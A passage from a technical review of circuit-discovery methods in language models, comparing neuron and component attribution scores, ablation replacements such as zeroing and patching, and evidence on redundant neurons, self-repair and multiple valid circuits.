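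With these rules, the credit that RelP passes back through a layer adds up to the right total, but each neuron is not guaranteed to get the right share. Freezing the attention weights also means that a neuron gets no credit for changing where a later head attends, although this is an important part of how GPT-2 small does the name task. The selection therefore has to be tested by ablating the other neurons and checking whether the selected ones still work. Arora and colleagues ran that test on the unmodified model.

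RelP's advantage was much smaller for components. On the benchmark's tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, scoring edges with RelP gave an average CMD of 0.08, the same as EAP and slightly better than EAP-IG's 0.10. The scoring method seems to matter more for neurons than for edges between components.

With RelP, neuron circuits were also about as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of rarely active features. At least for subject-verb agreement, then, neuron circuits were small enough to be useful, though many researchers had turned to sparse autoencoder features because they expected neuron circuits to be too large.

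### Searching for groups of neurons in ordinary text

Subject-verb agreement is a narrow task with carefully matched prompts. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, started from ten million prompts instead, mostly taken from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. They did not choose any behaviours in advance. For each prompt, they scored every MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B at the last token:

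$$a = \left|\, h\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial h} \,\right|$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the token the model considers most likely. This is a single-gradient score, with zero in place of a corrupted activation. They kept the top five neurons in each layer, linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the network of links into groups. They kept groups of up to 128 neurons.

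They then tested the groups on new prompts. A group explains a prompt, within some chosen set of layers, if it passes three tests:

- Setting the group's neurons in those layers to zero changes the model's prediction substantially, with a KL divergence of at least 0.7.
- Setting nearly all MLP neurons in those layers to zero also changes it by at least 0.7, which shows that the layers matter.
- Setting all of them to zero except the group changes it by at most 0.2.

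The second and third tests also keep a few neurons that rank in the top five on more than 20% of prompts. All three tests leave attention and the other layers' MLP blocks intact.

One of the groups helps the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing six of the group's neurons, spread over six layers, gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping those six and four of the frequently used neurons, while removing the other 86,006 MLP neurons in those layers, gave a median of 0.053.

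At least one group passed all three tests on 10.3% of new prompts, including prompts where the group explained the contribution of only one layer. The share was 8.7% for explanations covering at least four layers and 3.3% for those covering at least twelve. For groups of 16 neurons or fewer, the share was still 6.7% for explanations covering at least one layer.

Some of this coverage would occur by chance, since there are thousands of groups and many sets of layers to try. In a separate run on one million prompts, Shilov and colleagues randomly swapped neurons between groups, keeping each group's size and layers the same. The shuffled groups explained 2.9% of prompts, nearly a third as many as the real groups, which explained 9.9%. The real groups therefore contain information about which neurons work together.

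The same run compared ways of scoring neurons:

| Score used to choose neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---:|
| Activation × gradient | 9.9% |
| Gradient alone | 6.3% |
| Activation alone | 2.7% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.9% |

Selecting neurons by activation alone was no better than chance, because a neuron can be very active without affecting the next word. The gradient indicates whether the activation matters to the output.

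Shilov and colleagues also compared their scores with earlier work on arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues had found 28 neurons in layer 18 that add numbers, including in questions about hours, months and weekdays. Shilov and colleagues ranked the layer's 14,336 neurons by their average score on each kind of question and looked for the known neurons among the top 40:

| Questions | Known neurons | In the top 40 | Share |
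|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Addition | 28 | 17 | 61% |
| Hours | 26 | 20 | 77% |
| Months | 16 | 13 | 81% |
| Weekdays | 15 | 14 | 93% |

A random choice of 40 neurons would include a known one less than a tenth of the time, so the simple score is good at ranking relevant neurons near the top. It is less clear how many irrelevant neurons it also ranks there. For weekdays, 26 of the top 40 were not on the earlier list, and they could be errors or neurons that the earlier method missed. That method chose neurons by how well their output vectors matched directions learned from arithmetic prompts, so its list can't be treated as complete.

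Most of the groups the search found are simple. Common phrases such as "each other" account for 42% of the groups that Shilov and colleagues classified, and another 20% mainly suppress or promote particular words. Only 4% involve retrieving facts, copying from the prompt or calculating. Their method covers only the last token, so it can miss behaviours that depend on neurons at several positions. The other 90% of prompts may depend on larger sets of neurons, or on small groups that the search failed to find.

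### One model at both levels

None of these studies scores components and neurons in the same way on the same task. Seth and colleagues do, using their toolkit CircuitKIT on the name task in Llama 3.2 1B. They kept the top 70% of units at each level and measured faithfulness in two ways, first by patching everything outside the circuit and then by setting it to zero:

| Units scored | Method | Units kept | Faithfulness with patching | Faithfulness with zeros |
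|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Components | EAP | 371 of 528 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| Components | EAP-IG | 371 of 528 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Neurons | EAP | 825,754 of 1,179,648 | 0.89 | −0.35 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 825,754 of 1,179,648 | 1.00 | 0.24 |

Seth and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG stays faithful at the neuron level, which is true when ablation is done by patching. With zero ablation, both methods did worse on neurons than on components, and EAP did much worse. Its neuron circuit had an average logit difference of −0.57, against 1.69 for the full model, so the wrong name had the higher logit on average. The gap between the two methods again suggests that neuron scores are more sensitive than component scores to how the gradient is computed.

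The drop for EAP-IG, from 0.35 to 0.24, is less dramatic than it might seem, because neither circuit is close to the full model. The reported figures imply a logit difference of about 0.6 for the component circuit and 0.4 for the neuron circuit. The drop could also be partly chance, since the experiment covers one task with one random seed.

The experiment also mostly tests attention units rather than MLP neurons. Llama 3.2 1B has 131,072 MLP neurons, in 16 blocks of 8,192. The other 1,048,576 units, or 89% of the total, must come from attention. That is the model's 512 heads multiplied by the 2,048 coordinates of its residual stream, so each of these units is one head's contribution to one coordinate. Output coordinates like these did badly in Arora and colleagues' comparison. We would learn much more about neurons in MLP blocks from a version of the experiment that scored only hidden units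 and left the attention heads whole. Seth and colleagues' toolkit could probably run it with few changes.

### Why finer scores can be noisier

A block's score can be accurate even when its neurons' scores are noisy, because sampling errors partly cancel when the scores are added. Suppose a block has 3,072 neurons with the same true effect, and each neuron's score is off by an independent random amount. The sum of the true effects grows in proportion to the number of neurons, but the typical error of the sum grows only with the square root of that number. The relative error of the block's score is then $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ times smaller than that of a single neuron's score. Real errors are not fully independent, so the benefit is smaller in practice. For example, if a saturated output makes every neuron's gradient too small, adding the scores does not help.

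Having more candidates makes this worse. About 0.27% of normally distributed errors are more than three standard deviations from zero. At that rate, one or two of the 528 components of Llama 3.2 1B would score high by chance. About 350 of its 131,072 MLP neurons would too, which is more than Arora and colleagues' entire circuit for subject-verb agreement. A researcher who takes the highest scores from a longer list needs more prompts, or a second sample, to separate real effects from chance.

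Keeping whole blocks also protects against errors in neuron scores. A method that selects neurons individually loses any useful neuron whose score is underestimated and falls too low, whereas a method that keeps the whole block retains that neuron. Some of the faithfulness of coarse circuits may therefore come from the extra neurons they keep.

In one respect, single-neuron scores should be more accurate than block scores, because gradient estimates work best for small changes and patching one neuron changes the model much less than patching a whole block. But building a circuit means removing thousands of neurons at once, which moves the model far from the point where the gradient was measured, whether the method scored neurons or blocks.

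The most direct check is to repeat the scoring on a different sample of prompts and see whether the same units score highest. For components, they mostly do. Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG on three samples for each of two tasks in six models. Two circuits shared 80% to 92% of the components found in either one, compared with about 54% for two random selections of 70% of the components. They have not yet reported the same measurement for neurons, and Haider and colleagues compared only neuron counts across their five runs. So far, the evidence that scores are stable is better for components than for neurons.

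### Edits aimed at a whole component

Researchers also use circuits to decide where to change a model, such as to correct a fact or shrink the model. A high score for an MLP block justifies looking inside it, but is only a weak reason to edit the whole block. In Haider and colleagues' greater-than circuit, 82% of the neurons in the retained blocks were unnecessary for the task. Editing a whole block would change those neurons too, and they may be important for other tasks.

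Some editing methods do change a whole block. Seth and colleagues' toolkit includes two, ROME and MEMIT, and restricts them to MLP blocks in the circuit. Both add a correction to one of the block's weight matrices, which generally alters the weights of every neuron in the block. The editing methods, rather than the circuit, protect other inputs. They use statistics about the block's usual activations, collected from a large body of text, to find a correction that has little effect on those inputs.

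Fine-tuning experiments suggest that the size of an edit can matter more than its exact location. Seth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on yes-or-no questions while allowing only 30% of its components to change. Across 16 combinations of model and scoring method, choosing components by their scores gave almost exactly the same accuracy as choosing them at random. Both kinds of restricted training harmed the model's general ability to predict text less than training all the weights did.

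The choice of components matters much more when the edit removes them. Seth and colleagues also removed 30% of the same model's heads and MLP blocks, using different scores to decide which ones to drop. The model kept 99% of its original accuracy with one learned-mask method, 87% with EAP, 57% with EAP-IG and 52% with a random choice. Across ten scoring methods, those with more faithful circuits under patching tended to do worse, with a rank correlation of −0.78. This result, from one model and one task, shows that a faithful circuit can be a poor guide to which components are safe to remove.

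Editing a single neuron can have a precise effect. Arora and colleagues asked a version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing a given city, such as Dallas, and looked for neurons that push it towards naming a capital. By changing the activation of one neuron in layer 23, they could make the model name the state instead of its capital in most of their 50 examples. In the Dallas example, suppressing a small group of neurons related to Texas made the model name the capital of a different state, but changing a group that seemed to represent the idea of a state had no effect on the top answer.

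An edit this narrow can also fail because other neurons have the same effect. Removing any one of Shilov and colleagues' six neurons for "an" barely changes the prediction. Neuron scores are therefore best used to choose which edits to try. The researcher still has to make the edit, check that the behaviour changes as intended, and test the model on unrelated tasks.

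## How the result depends on what replaces a removed neuron

Removing a neuron means replacing its activation $h_i$ with some value $r_i$, and whether the neuron looks important can depend on that value. The replacement changes the MLP block's output by $(r_i - h_i)\,v_i$, so it has no effect when $r_i = h_i$.

| Method | Replacement | What harm from removal shows |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | The neuron's contribution matters |
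| Mean ablation | Its average over a chosen set of prompts | Its departure from that average matters |
| Patching | Its value on the corrupted prompt | The difference between the two prompts matters |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that does least harm | No constant can stand in for it |

The methods also differ in what the removed neurons together still add to the block's output. Under zero ablation they add nothing. Under mean or optimal ablation they add a fixed vector that does not depend on the prompt. Under patching they add a different vector for each prompt, computed by running the unmodified model on a nearly identical sentence. The 9,735 neurons in the name circuit that Haider and colleagues found therefore do not do the task by themselves, because the other 27,129 still supply values from the corrupted prompt. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*,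 call this kind of replacement a partial ablation because it can still carry useful information about the original input.

### A neuron that stays at 3.0

A hypothetical neuron has an activation of 3.0 on every prompt in the name task, including the Mary and John sentence and its corrupted version. Its activation averages 0.4 on ordinary text. Each unit of activation adds 1 to the logit of every first name.

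| Replacement | Value | Change in the names' logits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Corrupted prompt | 3.0 | 0 |
| Average over the name task | 3.0 | 0 |
| Optimal constant for the name task | 3.0 | 0 |
| Average over ordinary text | 0.4 | −2.6 |
| Zero | 0 | −3.0 |

Suppose "Mary" and "John" together have 51% of the probability and the rest goes to words that are not names, such as "the". Setting the neuron to zero divides the odds of a name by $e^3 \approx 20$, so the names' share falls to about 5%. Patching the same neuron has no effect, so calling it "irrelevant" under patching means only that it does not carry the difference between these two prompts.

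The logit difference would miss this neuron even under zero ablation, because both names lose the same amount. KL divergence would detect it.

Conversely, zero-ablating a neuron changes nothing if its activation is already 0 on the clean prompt, but if its activation is 2.0 on the corrupted prompt, patching it adds $2.0\,v_i$ to the block's output. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a general version of this for a simplified model. The effect of patching depends on how much an activation differs between the prompts, the effect of ablation depends on the activation itself, and neither quantity limits the other.

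Which neurons count as constant depends on the corrupted prompt. For example, a neuron that is active whenever a name appears twice would be active on both the clean sentence, which repeats "John", and the corrupted one, which repeats "Mary", so patching between them would miss it. Wang and colleagues took their replacement values from prompts with three different names, and those values would reveal the neuron. Mueller and colleagues accordingly say that the corrupted input largely defines the task.

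GPT-2's attention covers only the current token and earlier ones, so every activation before the first changed word is identical in the two runs. In the Mary and John pair, the prompts first differ at the tenth of 14 tokens, so patching a neuron changes nothing at the first nine positions, which include the first mention of both names. The same is true of the first seven of 12 tokens in "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17". A neuron that node pruning removes therefore keeps its normal activation at those positions, whereas zero ablation would set it to zero at every position.

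### The case for corrupted activations

Haider and colleagues give two reasons for using corrupted activations. First, zeros and averages can put the model into states it does not normally enter, and a circuit may work in such a state because the remaining parts compensate rather than through the model's usual mechanism. They compare this risk to the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that a large enough random network already contains subnetworks that can do a task without training. A search over masks might likewise combine neurons into a new solution that the full model does not use. Second, corrupted activations push the model towards the wrong answer, so a circuit has to overcome them to produce the right one.

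Some evidence supports the second point. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), patching the most important 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5 32B lowered accuracy more than setting them to zero or to their averages. But the greater-than task is a weaker challenge than swapping the names, because its corrupted prompts omit information about the right answer without favouring a wrong one.

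The first point is stronger for whole components than for neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral output for a component. But zero is an ordinary value for a single hidden neuron in GPT-2, which outputs almost exactly zero whenever its input is strongly negative. Setting tens of thousands of these neurons to zero together is far less ordinary.

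Patching can also create states the model does not normally reach. Each corrupted value comes from a real run of the model, but a patched run mixes values from a sentence about John's gift with values from a sentence about Mary's. Patching does not rule out compensation either. Haider and colleagues' name circuit separates the two names more sharply than the full model does, so it is not simply the original mechanism with unused parts removed.

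Patching also needs matched pairs of prompts, which are easy to write for templated tasks but hard for most text. Shilov and colleagues used zero ablation on prompts from web pages and Wikipedia, where no such pairs exist.

Gao and colleagues prefer to replace each removed node with its average activation on the pretraining data, which they say gives much more complete circuits than patching. This may be because averaging forces the circuit to keep neurons like the constant one, whose average over general text is far from 3.0. Gao and colleagues concede that sampling the replacement values from the pretraining data would be a harder test. Arora and colleagues also use averages, but compute them on the same dataset they use to measure faithfulness. A neuron with the same activation on all of those prompts would drop out of their circuits, as it does under patching.

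### Choosing the least harmful constant

Li and Janson separate two ways in which a replacement can do harm. It can delete information that the model needs, or it can insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. Only the deletion shows that the original activation was useful. They try to minimise spoofing by choosing, for each ablated component $A$, the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\bigl(M_A(x,a),\, M(x)\bigr)$$

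where $M(x)$ is the full model's output, $M_A(x,a)$ is its output with $A$ fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the distance between them. They find $a^*$ by gradient descent, starting from the average. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less harm on average. A randomly drawn value, for example, gives the average of the losses for many constants, and the best constant can't be worse than that average.

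The comparison covers every attention head and MLP block in GPT-2 small on the name task. The second column gives the harm from optimal ablation as a share of the harm from each method, for the median component. The third column shows how closely each method's ranking of components agrees with the ranking from patching.

| Replacement | Optimal ablation's harm as a share | Rank correlation with patching |
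|---|---:|---:|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Random prompt from the task | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Average over the task | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Matched corrupted prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, then, about nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation comes from the inserted zero rather than the lost information. This supports Haider and colleagues' objection to zeros, at least for whole components. Patching also looks reasonable, because its results are closest to those of optimal ablation.

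The gap is wider for circuits. At 1,000 edges on the name task, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a KL divergence 32% lower than the best under patching, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under random resampling. Li and Janson conclude that patching still involves substantial spoofing when most of a model's edges carry corrupted values.

Optimal ablation would still remove the constant neuron, because the best constant for it is 3.0. The fitted constants can supply information common to all the task's prompts, such as that a name should come next. They may also allow some of the compensation that worries Haider and colleagues, since training adjusts them until the remaining circuit works well. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the best constants depend on which other parts are missing. ACDC would have to refit them for every edge it tests.

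### One published circuit under different tests

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit fixed and changed only the test. They took the name circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand, which recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference in the original test. That test replaced whole nodes with averages from three-name prompts and kept each head only at the token positions where the circuit uses it. Miller and colleagues then varied three of these choices:

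- Ablating edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores.
- Using values from individual three-name prompts instead of averages gave lower scores. The difference was clear for nodes ($p = 0.00001$) but not statistically significant for edges.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of sparing the positions that the circuit specifies, gave consistently lower scores.

Ablating edges at specific positions gave a median score well over 100%. This is awkward because Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of edges at specific positions, so this test best matches their claim. The higher score is also surprising because ablating edges generally removes more of the model than ablating nodes does. Some of the extra edges removed presumably lowered the model's preference for the right name.

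Smaller details also affected the scores. Scores rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the averages, and they were higher for one order of the two names than for the other. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores. For example, if the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, the first method gives 89%, while the second averages 75% and 200% to give 138%.

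Scores for individual prompts also varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can thus match the model well on average but poorly on many prompts.

Node pruning ablates nodes at every position, replacing their activations with values from individual prompts. Each of these choices gave the lower score in Miller and colleagues' comparisons. Haider and colleagues' test is therefore fairly strict in these respects, but they also train their masks under the same conditions, which should help the resulting circuits pass.

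Miller and colleagues found a real version of the constant neuron in a tiny transformer whose weights come from a written program, so the correct circuit is known. The program computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge from the input to an attention head carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing that edge's value with one from another input therefore changes nothing, but setting it to zero removes the position information, and the transformer no longer computes the share correctly.

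Conmy and colleagues had counted this edge as part of the correct circuit, and three discovery methods that replace values with ones from other inputs had failed to recover that circuit fully. When Miller and colleagues left out edges that matter only under zero ablation, and made all three methods score edges, each one recovered the circuit perfectly. The original circuit had included edges that matter only under a type of ablation the methods did not use.

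### Later comparisons

More recent work confirms that the choice matters, especially for small circuits. Seth and colleagues used EAP-IG to keep 70% of the components in six models, then scored each circuit by patching everything outside it and by setting everything outside it to zero:

| Model | Names, patching | Names, zeros | Greater-than, patching | Greater-than, zeros |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
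| GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Phi-2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The twelve circuits score almost equally well under patching, but their scores range from 0.24 to 1.00 under zero ablation. The neuron circuit that the same researchers found in Llama 3.2 1B fits this pattern, with a perfect score under patching and a weak one under zero ablation.

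The choice of replacement can also change which discovery method looks best. On the name task in GPT-2 small, three versions of EAP all scored 1.00 under patching but 0.88, 0.70 and 0.22 under zero ablation. Contextual decomposition, which uses no gradients, scored 0.89 under patching and 1.00 under zero ablation. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a similar reversal, in which gradient methods that do well under patching do much worse under zero ablation.

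A method has an advantage when the test uses the same replacement as the search. Mueller and colleagues computed EAP scores with three kinds of replacement and tested all the resulting circuits by patching. On the name task in GPT-2 small, scores based on patching did best, with a CMD of 0.03, compared with 0.29 for averages and 0.30 for optimal constants. In the small transformer the team trained to contain a known circuit, scores based on patching did worst. They ranked a true edge above a false one 73% of the time, compared with 78% for averages and 77% for optimal constants.

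Very small circuits can fail completely under a different replacement from the one used to find them. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested circuits, found by patching, for completing the documentation of a Python function. Under mean ablation, circuits in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.92. Circuits that survived a change of replacement generally kept most of the model's edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues saw the same sensitivity in Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters. Accuracy was 35% to 90% after zeroing everything outside a circuit's nodes, but at most 0.5% after zeroing everything outside its edges.

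Conclusions drawn from removing only a few neurons seem less sensitive to the choice of replacement. In the Qwen2.5 32B experiment, removing the top 0.1% of neurons for one kind of task hurt that kind more than removing neurons chosen for other kinds did, with all three replacements. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a ranking of GPT-2 small's backup heads was also about equally accurate under four kinds of replacement, provided the ranking allowed for other heads being missing.

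Haider and colleagues removed between 74% and 91% of GPT-2 small's MLP neurons, so their circuits are among the most likely to depend on what replaces a removed neuron. They scored these circuits only with corrupted activations as the replacement. It would be useful to set the removed neurons to their averages over ordinary text instead and measure the KL divergence again. If the divergence barely changed, the neurons would be irrelevant in a much stronger sense. If it rose sharply, many of them probably contribute something the model uses on both versions of each prompt.

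The right replacement depends on the purpose. Patching ignores neurons that help produce a name of any kind, which is reasonable for studying how GPT-2 chooses between two names but not for compressing the model. Seth and colleagues stored most of a model's weights at low precision and compared nine ways of choosing which components to protect. Faithfulness under ablation predicted how much accuracy the model kept (rank correlation 0.73), but faithfulness under patching did not (0.23).

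### Neurons that are always on

Llama 3.1 8B seems to contain real neurons that resemble the constant one. The best candidates are the 17 frequently used neurons that Shilov and colleagues call "always on" and left active in their zero-ablation tests. A neuron's score estimates the effect of setting it to zero, so removing a neuron that keeps ranking highly should disturb predictions on many unrelated texts.

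The six neurons that favour a vowel after "an" were kept along with four others, in layers 2, 5, 12 and 13. With only those four left in the six layers, the median KL divergence was 3.15, so the four could not do the task alone. Adding the six almost restored the original prediction. Both runs kept the four, so the comparison does not show how much the four contribute.

If the four neurons matter, the working circuit for "an" has ten neurons in those layers, not six. The four also help with many other predictions, so leaving them out makes sense if the aim is to find what is special about "an". A count of everything the prediction needs would have to include them.

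Patching might not overlook these neurons. A neuron can be important on many prompts and still activate differently on each, in which case it might help distinguish the prompts. Patching the 17 neurons between matched prompts, and then setting them to zero on the same prompts, would settle the question. If zeroing did damage and patching did not, the neurons would be constant in the sense of the example.

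### A few hundred templated prompts

A neuron's mask reflects only the prompts used to train the mask, whatever replaces the neuron. Haider and colleagues' name prompts come from 30 templates, so 200 training examples give about seven per template. A neuron that matters in only one template affects roughly 3% of the training prompts, and the saving from removing it may outweigh the damage. The greater-than prompts come from five templates, filled with 120 nouns and start years from the twelfth to the twenty-second century. If every prompt uses the wording "from the year 1743 to the year", training cannot detect that a neuron helps the model process "from 1743 until". The pronoun prompts use popular American baby names from 2000, which leaves out most of the world's names.

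The tests also measure only the next token. A neuron that helps the model continue sensibly after "Mary" does not affect the score unless it also affects the choice of "Mary". Even for that token, removing a neuron can change the KL divergence without changing accuracy.

The 27,129 neurons that node pruning removed on the name task are therefore unnecessary for a specific contrast in a specific set of sentences, when corrupted activations replace their normal ones. Deleting them from GPT-2 small would set them to zero on every kind of text, which Haider and colleagues did not test.

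## Redundant neurons and alternative circuits for the same task

A neuron can take part in a computation and still be easy to do without, because other neurons may do the same job or it may push the model towards the wrong answer. Node pruning can remove both kinds of neuron, as well as neurons that do nothing. When parts of a model can replace each other, several different circuits may pass the same test, and a single search returns only one of them.

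### Six neurons that favour a vowel

Shilov and colleagues studied how the task is divided among the six neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". There is one neuron in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. The researchers tested all 64 subsets of these neurons, including the empty one, on 100 prompts where the full group was known to work. For each subset, they kept its neurons and the four "always on" neurons, set every other MLP neuron in those six layers to zero, and measured the KL divergence from the full model.

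| Neurons kept, by layer | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---:|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| 14 only | 0.68 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing any one of the six neurons makes almost no difference, but removing all six ruins the prediction. The strongest neuron, in layer 14, recovers most of the group's effect on its own. But a researcher who removed neurons one at a time would find it as dispensable as the other five.

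A neuron's effect also depends on which others are missing. Removing the layer 12 neuron raises the divergence by about 0.01 at most when the rest of the group is intact, but by 1.55 when the neurons in layers 5 and 14 are already removed.

Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting, and addition alone can produce it. Suppose each of six neurons adds 2 to the logits of words that begin with a vowel, and that without these neurons the logits of those words would be 4 lower than those of all other words.

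| Neurons left | Lead of vowel words | Their probability | KL divergence |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 8 | 99.97% | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 99.75% | 0.0015 |
| 3 | 2 | 88% | 0.12 |
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% | 4.0 |

Each neuron's contribution stays the same throughout, and none changes its activity to compensate for the loss of another. The first loss is harmless only because the vowel words were so far ahead.

A search for the smallest circuit would give a misleading list of the neurons involved. The pair in layers 5 and 14 does almost as well as all six, so a penalty on size would favour dropping the other four, even though they normally contribute too. At least eight of the 64 subsets have a divergence below 0.1, so which neurons the search keeps could depend on small details of its setup.

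Other groups have less redundancy. One group of seven neurons, in layers 23 to 27, helps the model copy a name from earlier in the prompt. In a passage about malware disguised as a file called Delta.exe, removing the group changes the predicted next word from "Delta" to "location". Removing just one neuron in layer 23 raises the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, which corresponds to giving the expected tokens, on geometric average, about 1,600 times less probability.

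In both experiments nearly all the other MLP neurons in the tested layers were already off. The copying neuron might matter less in an otherwise intact model, where neurons outside the group could make up for its loss.

### Backup behaviour and counterweights

Sometimes the remaining parts do change their behavior. Wang and colleagues saw this in GPT-2 small when other heads took over from the three that normally copy the right name. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one set of attention heads is ablated, other heads become more important, and it gave the phenomenon its name. As a result, a component's direct effect on the logits agreed much less than expected with the damage from ablating it, though both are natural measures of its importance.

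In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in models of several families and sizes, using ordinary training text instead of templates. Later components usually made up for only part of the lost effect. The amount they restored varied widely between prompts, and they sometimes overcorrected.

Part of this repair comes from the model's final normalisation step, not from a backup component. The step divides the residual stream by its overall size, so if removing a head shrinks that size from 10 to 9, every remaining contribution grows by 11%. Rushing and Nanda also found small sets of neurons that normally counteract a head's output and stop doing so when the head is removed.

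Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the second kind of repair is not really a response to damage. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons' activations gradually from their value on one statement to their value on the other, and measured how much a later neuron $r$ supported the right verdict at each point:

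$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 when the core neurons have their normal activations, −1 when they have the other statement's activations, and 0 halfway between. The constants $\text{own}_r$ and $\gamma_r$ belong to the later neuron. A neuron with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, because it works against the core's signal.

Suppose $\text{own}_r$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −1.5. In the intact model, the neuron contributes −1.0, so it pushes towards the wrong verdict. Its contribution is +0.5 at the halfway point and +2.0 with the core reversed. Its response to the core is the same in all three cases, but an experimenter who saw only the ablated model would take the neuron for a backup that had switched on.

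Of the 81 neurons and similar units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the effects at two others with a median error of 9% of the unit's range. The fixed weights between the core and a later unit also roughly predicted the strength of that unit's slope. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads tested followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

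This is good evidence that much apparent backup behaviour is already present before any ablation. However, the proportion of counterweights may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output weights clearly favoured or suppressed words for "true" or "false". They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This does not contradict Rushing and Nanda's results, because they studied whole heads on general text.

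Patching a counterweight tends to widen the right answer's lead, so removing it would not hurt accuracy. The margin term in node pruning's loss would also favor its removal. The pruned neuron could still have affected the answer on every prompt by making the model less confident.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely under its assumptions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) applies this idea to circuits. Its experiments used small networks trained on Boolean functions, which have true-or-false inputs and outputs, so that every candidate explanation could be checked.

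Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour with no error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Different algorithms could also match the network's internal computation perfectly. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar problem in language models. Their main task was to copy a token. The model sees five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and should output the target next. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

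The table shows how much the circuits overlap, measured as the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. For edges that ACDC selected for only one condition, the last column gives their average benefit on the other conditions as a fraction of their benefit on the condition they were selected for.

| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Benefit carried over |
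|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

Two circuits for the same condition differed nearly as much as two circuits for different conditions. In Pythia 1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three runs for a condition. But circuits from one run did just as well on another run's test prompts, with accuracy ratios of 0.990 to 1.017 across the five models. Edges that seemed specific to one frequency band helped almost as much with the other bands.

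A direct intervention supports this. In the four larger models, moving the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another made the output follow the first prompt at least 94% of the time.

Whole circuits were not always interchangeable. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits for the rarer words had 92.1% accuracy on the more common words, but circuits for the more common words had only 71.7% accuracy on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attributed this difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained many of the other circuits' edges.

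Their tests can detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to answer either by copying from the prompt or from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the two methods relied on different components, and edges found for one method gave no benefit on the other.

The 75 circuits also look like variations around a shared core rather than independent copies of the mechanism. Removing a circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six, whereas a second, fully separate circuit should have kept some of the task working. In the four larger models, edges selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy.

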